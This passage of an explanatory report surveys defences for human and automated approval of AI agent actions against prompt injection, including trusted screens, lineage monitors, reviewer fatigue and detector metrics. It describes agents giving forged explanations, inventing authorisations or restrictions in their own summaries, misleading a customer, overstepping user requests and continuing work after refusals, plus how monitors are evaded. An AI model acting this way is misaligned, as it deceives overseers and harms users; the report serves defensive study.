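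For the main test, Kodathala and colleagues used AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces also used to test classifiers and probes. They replayed the correct tool calls for each task and inserted the attacker's calls before the last important one, which gave 609 combinations of a user's task and an attack. Because no model chose the calls, the results show what happens after an attack takes control of the agent, but not how often attacks take control.

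In each case, the agent requested the attacker's action but gave a forged explanation describing the action the user wanted. One simulated approver compared whatever the screen showed with the user's task. Another believed the agent's explanation whenever it was visible. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Simulated approver | Request written by the agent | Trusted screen with the explanation | Trusted screen without the explanation |
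|---|---|---|---|
| Compares the screen with the task | 0.54 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Trusts the agent's words | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.05 |

For the approver that compares the agent's explanation with the recorded action, the remaining attack success rate of 0.03 came entirely from actions the company's policy allowed without approval, such as fetching a web page. In the banking tasks, which are closest to the Northgate payment, attack success fell from 0.67 to zero.

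The fall from 0.54 to 0.03 is less impressive than it looks, because the first approver almost can't fail once the real action is visible. It compares the whole screen with the screen that the correct action would have produced. Kodathala and colleagues call this approver an upper bound and say it is better than any person. The result shows that the screen contains the information needed to refuse the attack, but people may not use it. In an experiment reported in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), participants who saw the exact arguments still approved 43.3% of the requests they should have refused.

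The trusted screen didn't help the second approver because it still showed the forged explanation. That is a reason to remove the explanation altogether, but an honest explanation can include information that the arguments don't, such as a statement that the agent has not verified the new account. ASU's closed box is a compromise, and only a test with real reviewers could show how many open it and believe what they read.

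Leaving arguments off the screen can also let more attacks succeed. Kodathala and colleagues tried a screen that showed only the payee and the amount, which the payment rule requires. They tested it with a third simulated approver, which overlooks differences at rates they assumed, and with agents that described their actions honestly. About 20% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 6% for the full screen. An attacker's email could get through because the screen didn't show its subject, body or extra recipient.

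### What binding adds

Trusted rendering protects the reviewer's decision while it is being made, and binding protects it afterwards. Kodathala and colleagues scripted four attacks that occur after approval, including changing the arguments and using the same approval twice. All four succeeded every time when the approval covered only a session rather than a particular action, but none succeeded against ASU.

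They also checked the design with Tamarin, a program that searches for flaws in security protocols and can prove that certain attacks are impossible. It confirmed that ASU executes an action only if the reviewer approved that action, provided that three assumptions hold:

- The reviewer decides from the trusted part of the screen and not from the agent's explanation.
- Only the owner of a phone can register it as the approving device.
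- The web page that shows the action is honest.

Tamarin found an attack whenever one of these assumptions was removed. The protocol needs an honest page because a phone can sign a digest but doesn't display what the digest stands for, which is the old "what you see is what you sign" (WYSIWYS) problem.

Sending the request to a separate phone made no measurable difference in these experiments. A trusted screen on the agent's own computer gave the same result in 137 of 140 comparisons, and the other three differed only because that version had no "always allow" option. However, none of the attacks interfered with the computer's display. A phone is worth using if an attacker might take over the whole computer, or if the company needs a signed record to show an auditor.

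Neither measure does much to limit the number of requests an agent sends. When the agent could send unlimited requests, one simulated approver always ended up approving a bad one. ASU allows one open request per session and locks the agent out after three refusals, which reduced the attacker's success rate to between 0.45 and 0.60. These figures depend on assumptions about how often a person overlooks something, but limiting the number of requests clearly still leaves the attacker some chances.

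### Language models as approvers

Because some products now use an automated approver, Kodathala and colleagues gave the same requests to 15 current language models from nine companies. Each model saw the user's original request and had to approve or refuse one action. The test used 23 attacks and 11 harmless actions that resembled attacks, such as a large payment the user had asked for.

| What the model saw | Attacks refused | Harmless requests refused |
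|---|---|---|
| The agent's explanation only | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| The trusted screen, with the explanation | 0.98 | 0.16 |

Every model improved when it saw the trusted screen. In one test, the user had asked for a report to go to their boss, but the agent's email included a second address that the user had never mentioned. All 15 models approved the email when they read the agent's description, which left out the second address, and refused it when they saw the trusted screen.

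The low figure of 0.30 is a poor measure of the models' judgement, because many explanations contained nothing to object to. One attack and one harmless request had the same explanation, so no approver could have told them apart. The models did catch most attacks whose explanations repeated a suspicious web address.

Placeholder text in the test material caused most of the refusals of harmless requests. The researchers had filled messages and files with it to avoid using real content. The trusted screen displayed this text, and the models objected that the agent was sending a placeholder instead of the report. They gave this reason in 88 of the 103 refusals. Without those 88, the refusal rate for harmless requests would have been about 0.02. The placeholders can't explain the improvement in catching attacks, because the models would still have refused 0.92 of the attacks if every refusal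 in which a model mentioned a placeholder were counted as a miss.

The models also differed in how often they refused harmless requests. With the trusted screen, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Pro both refused every attack, but GPT-6 Luna Pro also refused 39% of the harmless requests, while Gemini 4 Argon refused none. There were only 11 harmless examples, many of them affected by placeholders, so these figures are a poor basis for choosing a model. A company would need to test the candidates on its own requests, with real message bodies.

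Once the language models had the trusted screen, the agent's explanation hardly affected their decisions, unlike those of the simulated approver that trusted the agent's words. Removing the explanation changed at most two of 34 decisions for any model. Most of the explanations were short descriptions of the action, so one that an attacker has written specifically to persuade an automated approver may have more effect.

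### Comparing the action with the task

The approvers did well partly because they could compare the action with the user's request. When the request names a specific target, ordinary software can make the same comparison without a reviewer. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) tested this with agents that use a web browser. Pages contained planted instructions to approve access that the user's task had never mentioned. A gate checked each approval against the account named in the task. In 70 runs, the agents sent 103 requests to approve such access, and the gate rejected all of them. When the task did name the action, the gate let all 73 runs finish.

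Blocking the action did not remove the attacker's influence on what the user read. In 49 of 53 runs of one attack, the agent's final answer listed the approval as a next step for the user, usually in the planted text's words. In two more runs, it falsely stated that the access had been approved. None of the answers mentioned that the instruction was outside the task. A user who followed the advice would be acting without the agent, so the gate could not block the action. The agent's finished work therefore needs checking too, particularly any steps it lists for the user.

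In the Northgate task, such a gate has nothing to check the account number against, because the clerk asked the agent to prepare the week's payments and never mentioned one.

### A true screen and a false reason

Suppose the Northgate company installs all of this. The gateway captures the payment, the screen shows the new account with a warning, and the phone signs the correct digest. If the clerk reads the agent's explanation, "account updated per finance", and approves the payment, the money still goes to the fraudster even though every component worked.

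The explanation is consistent with the action here, because the payment does use an updated account, but the stated reason is false. A digest records what the software will do, so the clerk can't learn from it whether finance confirmed anything. The warning about a new account may even seem to support the explanation, since the clerk would expect to see a new account after a change of bank.

To catch this, software has to treat the reason as a separate claim and find evidence for it. *Blocking at the Boundary* describes an agent that was about to refund $3,612.59 because of a planted statement that an earlier refund for the same order had never arrived. The checking system split the pending action into six parts, traced each to its source, and found that the claim about the earlier refund came only from the planted text. The company's payment record listed the order as already refunded, so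 the system blocked the refund. It allowed two legitimate refunds in the same session.

That worked because a record contradicted the claim. The Northgate company could create a similar record by having finance log every confirmed change of bank details in a place the agent can read but not alter. Software could then check "per finance" against the log, and a missing entry would be a good reason to stop the payment. Without such a log, the screen can at most show the clerk that the claim has no source except the invoice.

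A truthful screen can also be insufficient when the problem lies in an earlier step. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, the tool, file name and recipient are all acceptable, but the file contains data the user said must not leave the company. Only the file's lineage, the record of what it was made from, shows this.

### Mismatches without an attacker

A disagreement between the explanation and the recorded action is a good reason to stop the action, but it is weak evidence of a prompt injection. Agents also misdescribe their actions because they have made mistakes, as some did in *Bank-World*. Five payments there were $20.47 below the approved amount, which would not have helped anyone trying to steal money.

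*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) describes another case with no outsider involved. GPT-5.5 repeatedly told a customer that a refund should go through once someone corrected the order's eligibility. The refund tool had twice reported that the order was not eligible for return, and nothing indicated that a correction would change the outcome.

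False claims about permission are the most relevant to review requests. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) used experiments with no attacker to study how these claims arise in the summaries that agents write for themselves. When a long task fills an agent's context window, the agent writes a summary, drops most of the history and continues from the summary.

The agents worked on artificial office and programming tasks. For each task, a separate record listed which actions were allowed, which were forbidden and which needed approval. Software picked out sentences about permission that seemed to conflict with this record, and two AI readers judged whether they really did. These are the results for one set of new tasks:

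| | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries examined | 1,044 | 1,094 |
| Stated a restriction that did not exist | 13 (1.2%) | 26 (2.4%) |
| Stated an authorisation that did not exist | 1 (0.1%) | 14 (1.3%) |

The true rates may be higher, because the readers saw only the summaries that the software picked out. The readers' judgements are also uncertain, because both readers were copies of the same Claude model and their agreement with a human check of 60 items was limited.

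In one case, a colleague named Ben Mehta had approved renaming a folder and then withdrawn his approval. The agent wrote in its summary that he had approved it with a condition, and left out the withdrawal. Chu restarted the agent from that summary four times, and it renamed the folder in two of those runs. When Chu replaced the false sentence with neutral filler, the agent never renamed the folder. If this agent had asked a manager to approve the renaming, it could have written "approved by Ben Mehta", a claim much like "per finance", even though its history contained no planted text.

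Across two sets of such tests, agents that started from a false authorisation took an unauthorised action in 24 of 120 runs, compared with 7 of 120 when filler replaced the false sentences. Chu decided to combine the two sets only after seeing the results. A later set showed a smaller drop, from 17 of 48 runs to 11 of 48, which could be due to chance. When the agents had the full history instead of a summary, they took no unauthorised actions in the first two sets and four in the later one.

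Invented restrictions cause a different problem for reviewers, because they lead agents to request approval they don't need. Many of these restrictions seem to have come from a vague line in the developer's instructions, "Some actions need approval." Chu replaced it with a sentence that limited the approval requirement to actions named in the rules or the user's request. On new tasks, the share of summaries with an unsupported restriction fell from 1.8% to 0.3%, while the agents requested necessary approvals about as often as before. A developer can make this change in a minute if the rules already name every action that needs approval.

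The models in Chu's main tests are small, and larger commercial ones may make these errors more or less often. The errors still complicate the investigation of a flagged request, because the same false claim can come from an attacker or from the agent itself. The investigator can search the agent's history for the first place the claim appears. An outsider may have planted it if that place is an invoice or a web page, and the agent may have made it up if that place is the agent's own summary. But planted text can pass into a summary too, so the investigator needs the material from before the summary to be sure. A company should therefore keep the full history, even after the agent has dropped it from its context window.

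## What to show the reviewer and what to do with a flagged request

A reviewer often decides in less than a minute, so the developers of the approval screen have to choose which parts of the agent's history to show. The full history is helpful to an investigator who has a day to read it.

### Four approval screens compared

Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse requests from an agent that handled email, cloud documents and purchasing. Twenty people used each of four screens. Each person made 12 decisions, six of them on requests that broke a restriction the user had set, for a total of 960 decisions.

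The simplest screen showed only a short description of the action, and another added the exact arguments. The log screen also showed the user's original instructions and everything the agent had done, in order. The consequence screen contained the same facts as the log screen but organised them around the result of the action. It quoted the user's restriction, listed the pending action and stated the combined effect in a sentence or two, with links to the supporting events. The reviewer had to judge whether that effect broke the restriction.

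| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension score | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Showing them the full log instead of the short description reduced unsafe approvals by 22.5 percentage points, and organising the same facts by consequence reduced them by another 8.3. The second reduction may be due to chance. After adjusting for differences between participants and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimated it at 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8.

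The log screen added the user's instructions and the agent's history at the same time, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Quoting the instructions requires no tracking software, so it is the obvious change to try first.

Participants who saw the consequence screen also refused more legitimate requests, about 14% compared with 8% for the short description, and took twice as long. Participants who saw more information could answer more questions about what the agent was doing, which suggests that the better screens reduced unsafe approvals by improving understanding and not only by making people more suspicious.

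The participants were unpaid volunteers recruited through social media, and the researchers did not publicly commit to their analysis methods beforehand (preregistration). As in the HAT-Lab study, bad requests were far more common than in a real office, so the ranking of the screens is a better guide than the percentages.

The consequence screen didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of several steps. Participants approved 7 of 30 such requests whether they saw the log or the consequence screen. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one statement may compress these cases too much, and that reviewers may need to see the chain drawn out.

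### How the monitor traces a file

The statement of consequences is only as reliable as the record it is based on. In Hossain and colleagues' main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only summary totals to an outside auditor. Instructions planted in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. Nothing in the request itself looks wrong, so the monitor relies on the file's lineage.

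The monitor works as follows:

1. A recorder captures every tool call with its arguments and effects. It never reads the agent's own account of what it did.
2. When the agent writes a file, the monitor links the file to the material the agent made it from.
3. Before an important action, the monitor works out the combined effect, such as sending the auditor a file built from raw invoice rows.
4. It compares this effect with the user's restriction and returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown".

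If *L*(*z*) is the lineage of an item *z*, the rule for a new file made from *k* inputs is:

> *L*(new file) ⊇ *L*(input 1) ∪ *L*(input 2) ∪ … ∪ *L*(input *k*)

The new file keeps the ancestry of every input, even if the agent copied nothing from some of them. Renaming or reformatting a file therefore doesn't remove its connection to sensitive data. But a legitimate file of totals also comes from the raw rows, so the monitor has to check how the agent made the file as well as which inputs it used.

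The verdict is "unknown" when the record is incomplete, for example because a tool did something the recorder couldn't capture. The monitor checks for this first, so it never treats missing evidence as a sign of safety.

Hossain and colleagues tested the monitor on 120 checkpoints where the agent was about to break a restriction. It flagged 107 of them (89.2%), missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. At 120 harmless checkpoints, it raised five false alarms and returned "unknown" twice. The violating checkpoints came from 24 attacks, each scripted in five versions, so they were less varied than 120 separate attacks would be.

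The monitor caught 69 of the 80 violations that depended on earlier steps when the user's restriction was included and 30 when it was not, and false alarms rose from five to fifteen without it. A general warning that an action is sensitive is therefore a poor substitute for a rule about what the user wants. Even with the restriction, the monitor caught only 60 of these violations when attacks were designed in advance to evade it, and 51 when there were gaps in the recorded events.

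In the Northgate case, lineage would trace the new account number to the invoice. But the clerk's instruction didn't mention an account, so the monitor could return "allowed" unless the company has a written rule, such as "pay suppliers only at the account on file".

### How reviewers change with practice

A good screen helps only while people keep reading it. In *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), Yu, Jia and colleagues studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI coding agents on GitHub. Across 11,429 reviews over about seven months, reviewers approved 27.9% of the pull requests in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. The rates are low because many reviews only leave comments.

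Yu and colleagues checked several other explanations:

- The date could matter more than the reviewer's experience, perhaps because agents improved over the year. In statistical models fitted to each reviewer separately, approval rose with experience and hardly changed with the date.
- Later pull requests might have been easier to review, but their median size did not fall.
- Reviewers might have become more lenient about everything. But approval of code written by people in the same repositories fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June.

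The comparison with human-written code is the most convincing of these. A reviewer's experience increases with the date, and the median reviewer had only 17 reviews, so there is very little data for separating the effect of experience from the effect of date.

None of this shows that reviewers made more mistakes, because Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality. The main agents in the study all received updates during 2025, which may have improved their code, and better code would deserve more approvals. The average number of comments on specific lines also fell, from 1.01 per review to 0.79. They interpret this as declining effort, but better code would also attract fewer comments, so the evidence is weaker than they suggest. They recommend rotating reviewers and having someone else check long runs of approvals, which would be sensible whatever the cause.

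Many programmers say they don't read permission requests carefully. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. About 48% said they read the requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate how careful they are, so the true figures may be worse. In a smaller study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "always allow" just to make prompts go away.

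Salerno and colleagues conclude that a product should not treat repeated approvals as a preference. If a clerk approves fifty payments without reading them, software that learns from those approvals may stop requesting approval for any payment. Salerno and colleagues also recommend showing whether an action can be undone, such as whether a file to be deleted has a backup, because practitioners care about this as much as about the type of action.

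### Prompts that don't show the effect

Some review requests contain too little information for even a careful reviewer to judge them. For *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of agents damaging, deleting or exposing files, or of flaws that could let them do so. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the reported cases. Users had turned on automatic approval in 80 of these, and the approval prompt was uninformative in 31, with some cases in both groups.

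A command that runs a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any code. In one case, Codex asked to run a string of shell commands to replace one word in a file. The reviewer would have had to work out the effect from the code, and one of the options was to stop being asked about that kind of command.

These are reports of things going wrong, so they can't show how often people approve such prompts safely. Only 21 of the 290 reports involved prompt injection. But an attacker would benefit from the same uninformative prompts, because a reviewer who can't predict what a command will do can't tell whether it is harmful.

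Zhong and colleagues propose showing people what a command did instead of asking them to predict it. Their system, YoloFS, puts the agent's changes in a staging area and shows the user a list of files the agent changed, deleted or renamed. The real files stay as they were until the user accepts the changes. In 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the damage was still in the staging area, where the user could reject it.

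Staging works only for changes that software can hold back. Software can't undo the theft of a password, so YoloFS requires approval before the agent can open sensitive files. Software also can't undo a payment once the bank has sent the money, so approval has to come first.

### A procedure for flagged requests

The company needs to decide in advance what happens when a detector or a comparison with company records flags a request. These steps combine findings from several sources, and nobody appears to have tested them together.

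1. Hold the action.
2. Show the reason for the flag beside the evidence.
3. Hide the agent's explanation.
4. Confirm the facts through a contact that did not come from the request.
5. Quarantine the source.
6. Check earlier approvals that drew on the same source.
7. Record the decision.

Software should hold the action itself, because agents sometimes ask permission for things they have already done. The hold should also cover other ways of achieving the same result. One programmer told Salerno and colleagues that after several refusals, the agent stopped asking but kept working, and the programmer couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. For the Northgate payment, the company should hold every payment to the new account, not just one tool call.

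The reason for the flag has to be something the reviewer can check, such as "This account number differs from the one in the supplier file", with both numbers on the screen. "Possible prompt injection, score 0.93" may worry a clerk but gives them nothing to look up. In the HAT-Lab experiment, warnings helped most where participants had an easy way to check.

One argument for hiding the agent's explanation is that the explanation can make a weak request look complete. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) warns that a well-written explanation may lead a reviewer to overlook missing evidence. The experimental support is limited because it comes mainly from the simulated approver that Kodathala and colleagues programmed to trust the agent's words.

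Once a request is flagged, the agent's reasoning is the part most likely to repeat a planted claim. The company can keep that reasoning for whoever investigates and still show the reviewer the agent's data sources and the possible consequences. This seems to conflict with advice from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* lists it as a mistake to show reviewers only the proposed action, without the agent's reasoning, its data sources or the possible consequences. That advice is reasonable for ordinary requests.

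Asking for confirmation doesn't help if the attacker can answer the request. Kodathala and colleagues recount a case in which two agents correctly distrusted an email, but then tried to verify their owner's identity by asking the possibly compromised account. In another, an agent double-checked before a destructive reset, but both confirmations came from the non-owner who had requested it. A clerk makes the same mistake by calling the phone number on a suspicious invoice. The number should come from a record made before the invoice arrived, in case the agent has already used the invoice to update the supplier file.

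Quarantine means moving the source somewhere the agent can't read it and keeping a copy as evidence. The planted text may also be in the agent's context window, summaries or saved memory, so it is safest to start a new session without any of these. Searching memory for suspicious wording is unlikely to be enough. *memorywire* (2026) reports a test in which the developers planted 30 harmful entries in an agent's memory and then tried to restore it. Text screening scored 0.036 on a scale from 0 to 1, where doing nothing scores 0. The best method used records of where each entry came from, but the developers had designed both the test and the memory system that did best on it.

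A company can also use lineage to check earlier approvals, by following the links forwards from a bad source to see what it affected. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing agents' evidence, notes that this works only if the system has stored the links between evidence, memory and actions. A company without those links can review everything it approved after the agent first opened the source, which takes longer but needs only an ordinary log.

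For each decision, AWS recommends recording the reviewer's identity, the times of the notification and the response, the action, the decision and any escalation. The company should add the reason for the flag and what the outside contact said. It should also record whether a refusal covers one action or a whole approach, a distinction made by Salerno and colleagues, because the agent needs this information before it looks for another route.

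### Blocking, escalating or only warning

Not every flag needs the full procedure. Software can block the action without asking anyone, escalate it to a person, or show a warning and let the work continue.

Blocking a flagged request doesn't depend on anyone's attention. Hossain and colleagues ran two small open-weight models and used their monitor as a gate that blocked both violations and unknowns. Unsafe actions fell from 52 to 6 in 120 runs for one model and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each model also completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks. When the recorder missed some events, the gate blocked many harmless actions as "unknown", and the share of legitimate tasks completed fell much further, to 76.7%. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending unknowns to a person instead, with a statement of what evidence is missing.

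Escalation makes sense when a person can find out something the software can't, but simply asking people is weak protection. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for.

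| Who decided which actions needed approval | Requests for excess actions that participants approved |
|---|---|
| Nobody: the system asked about every action | 40.3% |
| A language model, which passed on 10 of the 18 actions | 46.1% |
| The participants, who set rules in advance | 66.8% |

The model sent all seven excess actions to participants for approval and spared them eight other prompts, but they were no better at refusing the excess actions. The prompts described each action in the same neutral way in all three groups, so we can learn little from the experiment about escalations that include a reason and evidence. Some approvals may not have been mistakes. At least 84% of the participants in each group who were asked about calling the airport to confirm a flight approved it, perhaps because they thought it was a good idea. The agent also overreached without any planted text.

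Escalating more requests can make reviewers worse at judging each one. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with a reviewer who tires:

> reliability after *n* reviews = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

Turan models a reviewer who makes no errors for the first *C* reviews. After that, reliability falls by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20%. Turan applied this model to 125 actions by a coding agent. With *C* set to 25, 57% of the dangerous actions got through when the system escalated everything, and 42% got through when it escalated 64% of the actions. As Turan says, the result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, so a company can't use it to work out how many requests its own staff can handle. It does show how each unnecessary escalation can make a reviewer more likely to miss a dangerous action later.

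A warning alone is the least disruptive option, but it also gives the least protection. In HAT-Lab, people missed most attacks even with the strongest warning. A warning is reasonable when someone can undo the action later, as with a draft or a staged file change. Zhong and colleagues found that the damage was at least partly permanent in 40% of the reported cases where they could tell, so developers should check that an action is reversible before relying on a warning.

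AWS recommends first sorting actions by risk. The agent can read without approval, low-risk changes need one reviewer, and payments, deletions and messages to outsiders need something stricter, such as a second reviewer or approval through a separate channel. Fixed rules should determine the final risk level, because planted text could manipulate a language model that set it. If nobody responds in time, the action should normally stay blocked. AWS doesn't report any tests of this arrangement, but it follows the same principle as trusted rendering, that important decisions shouldn't depend on text an outsider can influence.

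Combining these points gives a company something like this:

| What the checks found | Response |
|---|---|
| The action breaks a definite rule, such as paying an account that finance has rejected | Block it and tell the user |
| An important value comes only from outside material, or the lineage is incomplete | Hold it and escalate, stating what is missing |
| A detector flagged a document, but the action is reversible and uses nothing from it | Show a warning and continue |

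### The Northgate request from flag to refusal

The text checks are unlikely to flag the Northgate invoice. The flag comes from a search of the supplier file, which has a different account number for Northgate. A payment is a high-risk action under AWS's tiers, and the account number to be paid comes only from the invoice, so the software holds the payment and escalates it.

The clerk sees this:

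| Part of the screen | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Your instruction | "Prepare the week's payments" |
| Pending action | Pay "Northgate Supplies" $18,400, account "20774103" |
| Reason for the hold | This is not the account in the supplier file |
| Where the number came from | The invoice only. Finance has no record of a change |
| Result if you approve | $18,400 goes to an account the company has never paid. The bank may not be able to return it |
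| Agent's explanation | Hidden while the request is on hold |

The clerk no longer sees the words "account updated per finance" and has a specific question to ask. The clerk rings finance on the internal number, and nobody there has confirmed a change. Someone in finance then rings Northgate on the number in last year's contract, and Northgate says it has not changed banks.

The clerk refuses this payment and any other to account 20774103. The agent can still pay Northgate at the old account once someone confirms that the company owes the money. The company quarantines the invoice and ends the agent's session.

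A search of the lineage then finds another approval. Two days earlier, the clerk had let the agent replace Northgate's phone number in the supplier file with one from the same invoice. If finance had called the number on file, the fraudster would have answered and confirmed the new account. Finance restores the old number, and the company records both decisions, the evidence and the two phone calls.

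If Northgate really had changed banks, the call would have confirmed the new account. The check would have made the payment late and taken perhaps twenty minutes of two people's time.

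## Measuring the checks and setting a threshold

A twenty-minute delay is worthwhile if it stops an $18,400 fraud, but the same delay occurs every time a check holds up a harmless request. Whether a check is worth having depends on how many requests affected by prompt injection it catches, how many harmless ones it delays, and how reviewers respond to both. A company can measure these using test requests whose correct answers it already knows.

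### Building the test set

Most published tests of detectors use a single prompt, document or tool result as the test item. A test of review requests needs the whole request: the user's task, the material the agent read, the agent's explanation, the recorded action and the screen the reviewer would see.

Each request needs two labels, one for whether the reviewer should refuse it and one for whether prompt injection affected it. If an agent asks to archive files but its action would delete them by mistake, the reviewer should refuse, but a prompt injection detector that doesn't flag the request has not missed an attack.

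| Kind of request | Example | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Matched pair | Two requests to pay Northgate at a new account. Finance has logged the change in only one case | Whether a check reacts to the fraud or to any new account |
| Honest mistake | The agent asks to archive drafts, but the recorded action deletes them | Whether the comparison with the recorded action works without an attacker |
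| Harmless but suspicious-looking | A large payment that the user asked for | False alarms on unusual but proper work |
| Long material | A false note deep inside a long contract | Whether a detector loses the note among harmless text |
| Other languages | Honest and doctored invoices in Persian | Whether rules built for English flag normal spelling |
| Held-out source | A supplier, tool or style of attack that nobody used while building the check | Whether the check has only learned its own examples |

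Hossain and colleagues used 12 of their 36 matched pairs to develop their monitor and kept the other 24 to test it. Kodathala and colleagues included harmless requests with an urgent tone, two recipients the user had named, and a genuine web address in non-Latin characters. A check that refuses all of these harmless requests would still score very well on a test made only of attacks.

The two requests in a pair should differ in a fact that at least one check can access, such as the entry in finance's log. A few pairs that the software can't tell apart are still worth including, because they show whether reviewers phone to confirm.

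Liu labelled injected tool results by comparing each one with its clean version, because the software changed the line breaks and a search for the planted words would have missed some of them. Review requests are harder to label this way because an agent may word its explanation differently each time, so a person has to check whether the planted text changed the request. If the agent ignored the planted text, the request belongs in a separate group for unaffected requests.

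### Why held-out sources matter

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested detectors that read the record of an agent's tool calls after it has finished. They trained several on AgentDrift, a collection of 12,536 artificial records, and tested them on recordings from AgentDojo. The AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.52, no better than guessing. One of these detectors had reached 0.996 when trained and tested within AgentDojo. In each collection, superficial features such as fixed attack wording were enough to separate attacks from normal work.

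The ranking of the detectors reversed when fewer than about half of the tool calls in a test used tools from the training data. A company that connects its agent to a new tool, such as a payment system, should therefore repeat its tests.

Public benchmarks are more useful for comparing detectors' false alarms than for comparing their detection. Liu measured how closely detector rankings matched between benchmarks, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Between the two simulated workplaces, agreement was 0.67 for false alarms and 0.28 for detection. Between AgentDojo and BIPIA, agreement for detection was 0.01. But false alarms on ordinary prose were a poor guide to false alarms on tool results. One of Protect AI's classifiers flagged 1.2% of business emails and 66.9% of harmless tool results in τ-bench.

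### What to report

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Detection rate | Share of affected requests that the detector flags |
| False alarm rate | Share of unaffected requests that the detector flags |
| Unsafe approval rate | Share of requests that reviewers should refuse but approve |
| Legitimate approval rate | Share of requests that reviewers should approve and do approve |
| Reviewer time | Time from opening the request to answering it, including any phone calls |

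The approval rates have to appear together, because a reviewer who refuses everything has a perfect unsafe approval rate of zero. The median reviewer time describes a typical request, but a company needs the mean to work out how many reviewers to employ, because a few twenty-minute phone calls add to the total workload but hardly change the median.

A single score can hide how a detector performs at the threshold a company uses. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) distinguishes between ranking texts by risk, which AUROC measures, and deciding which ones to block. A detector can rank texts well overall and still block too much legitimate work at any threshold that catches most attacks. The company should set the threshold before the test and, for each kind of request in the test set, report the share of attacks caught and the share of legitimate requests blocked at that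 threshold.

### What a test with no misses shows

Suppose a detector catches all 300 affected requests in a test. Its true miss rate could still be about 1%. If the miss rate is *p* and the requests are independent, the chance of seeing no misses is (1 − *p*)^300. The highest miss rate that is consistent with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

> (1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

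If a check misses none of the affected requests in a test, dividing 3 by the number of those requests gives an approximate 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate. Showing that the miss rate is below 0.1% would therefore take about 3,000 affected requests without a miss.

The calculation fails if many of the requests are versions of the same attack. If the monitor that Hossain and colleagues tested always caught or missed all versions of an attack together, their 120 violations would amount to only 24 independent trials, and a perfect result would still be consistent with a miss rate of about 12%.

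False alarm rates are uncertain too. If a detector flags 20 of 1,000 harmless requests, the measured rate is 2%, but the 95% interval runs from about 1.3% to 3.1%. For a company with 1,000 requests a day, that range means about 13 to 31 false alarms a day.

### Why most flags can be wrong

The share of flags that are correct, called precision, depends on the base rate as well as on the detector. If *b* is the base rate, *D* the detection rate and *F* the false alarm rate, then:

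> precision = *bD* / (*bD* + (1 − *b*)*F*)

When attacks are rare, even a small false alarm rate produces more false flags than true ones because there are so many harmless requests. *PIDS-Bench* calculates that one classifier's precision would fall from 89% when one in ten texts is an attack to 7% when one in a thousand is.

The formula also works on measured data. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026), which is not about prompt injection, describes a detector with an average precision of 95.5% in two collections made up mostly of target items. In a third collection, where only about a tenth of the items were targets, the formula predicted a precision of 17.7%, and the measured precision was 18.3%.

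Published tests rarely examine how the share of attacks affects a detector's precision. In the eleven evaluations of agent monitors that Abbasi and colleagues reviewed, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test sets, and no evaluation varied the share. One of their detectors had a respectable AUROC of 0.879, but at a base rate of 2% its precision was 7.6%, or about twelve false alarms for every attack it caught. Changing only the proportion of harmless cases that resembled attacks moved the precision between 3.9% and 11.7%.

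### A day with 1,000 requests

Suppose a company's agents send 1,000 review requests a day and prompt injection affects five of them. The detector catches 90% of the affected requests and wrongly flags 2% of the rest.

- It correctly flags 5 × 0.90 = 4.5 requests a day.
- It wrongly flags 995 × 0.02 = 19.9.
- Of its 24.4 flags, 4.5 are correct, which is 18%.

A detector with 18% precision can still be useful, because the company doesn't have to block the requests it flags. It can show them on the consequence screen that Hossain and colleagues tested and show the rest with the short description. The estimates below use the approval rates from that experiment. For unsafe requests, the rates were 24.2% with the consequence screen and 55.0% with the short description. For legitimate requests, they were 85.8% and 91.7%.

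With this arrangement, the expected number of harmful approvals is:

> 4.5 × 0.242 + 0.5 × 0.550 ≈ 1.36 a day

The number of harmless requests that reviewers wrongly refuse is:

> 19.9 × 0.142 + 975.1 × 0.083 ≈ 84.1 a day
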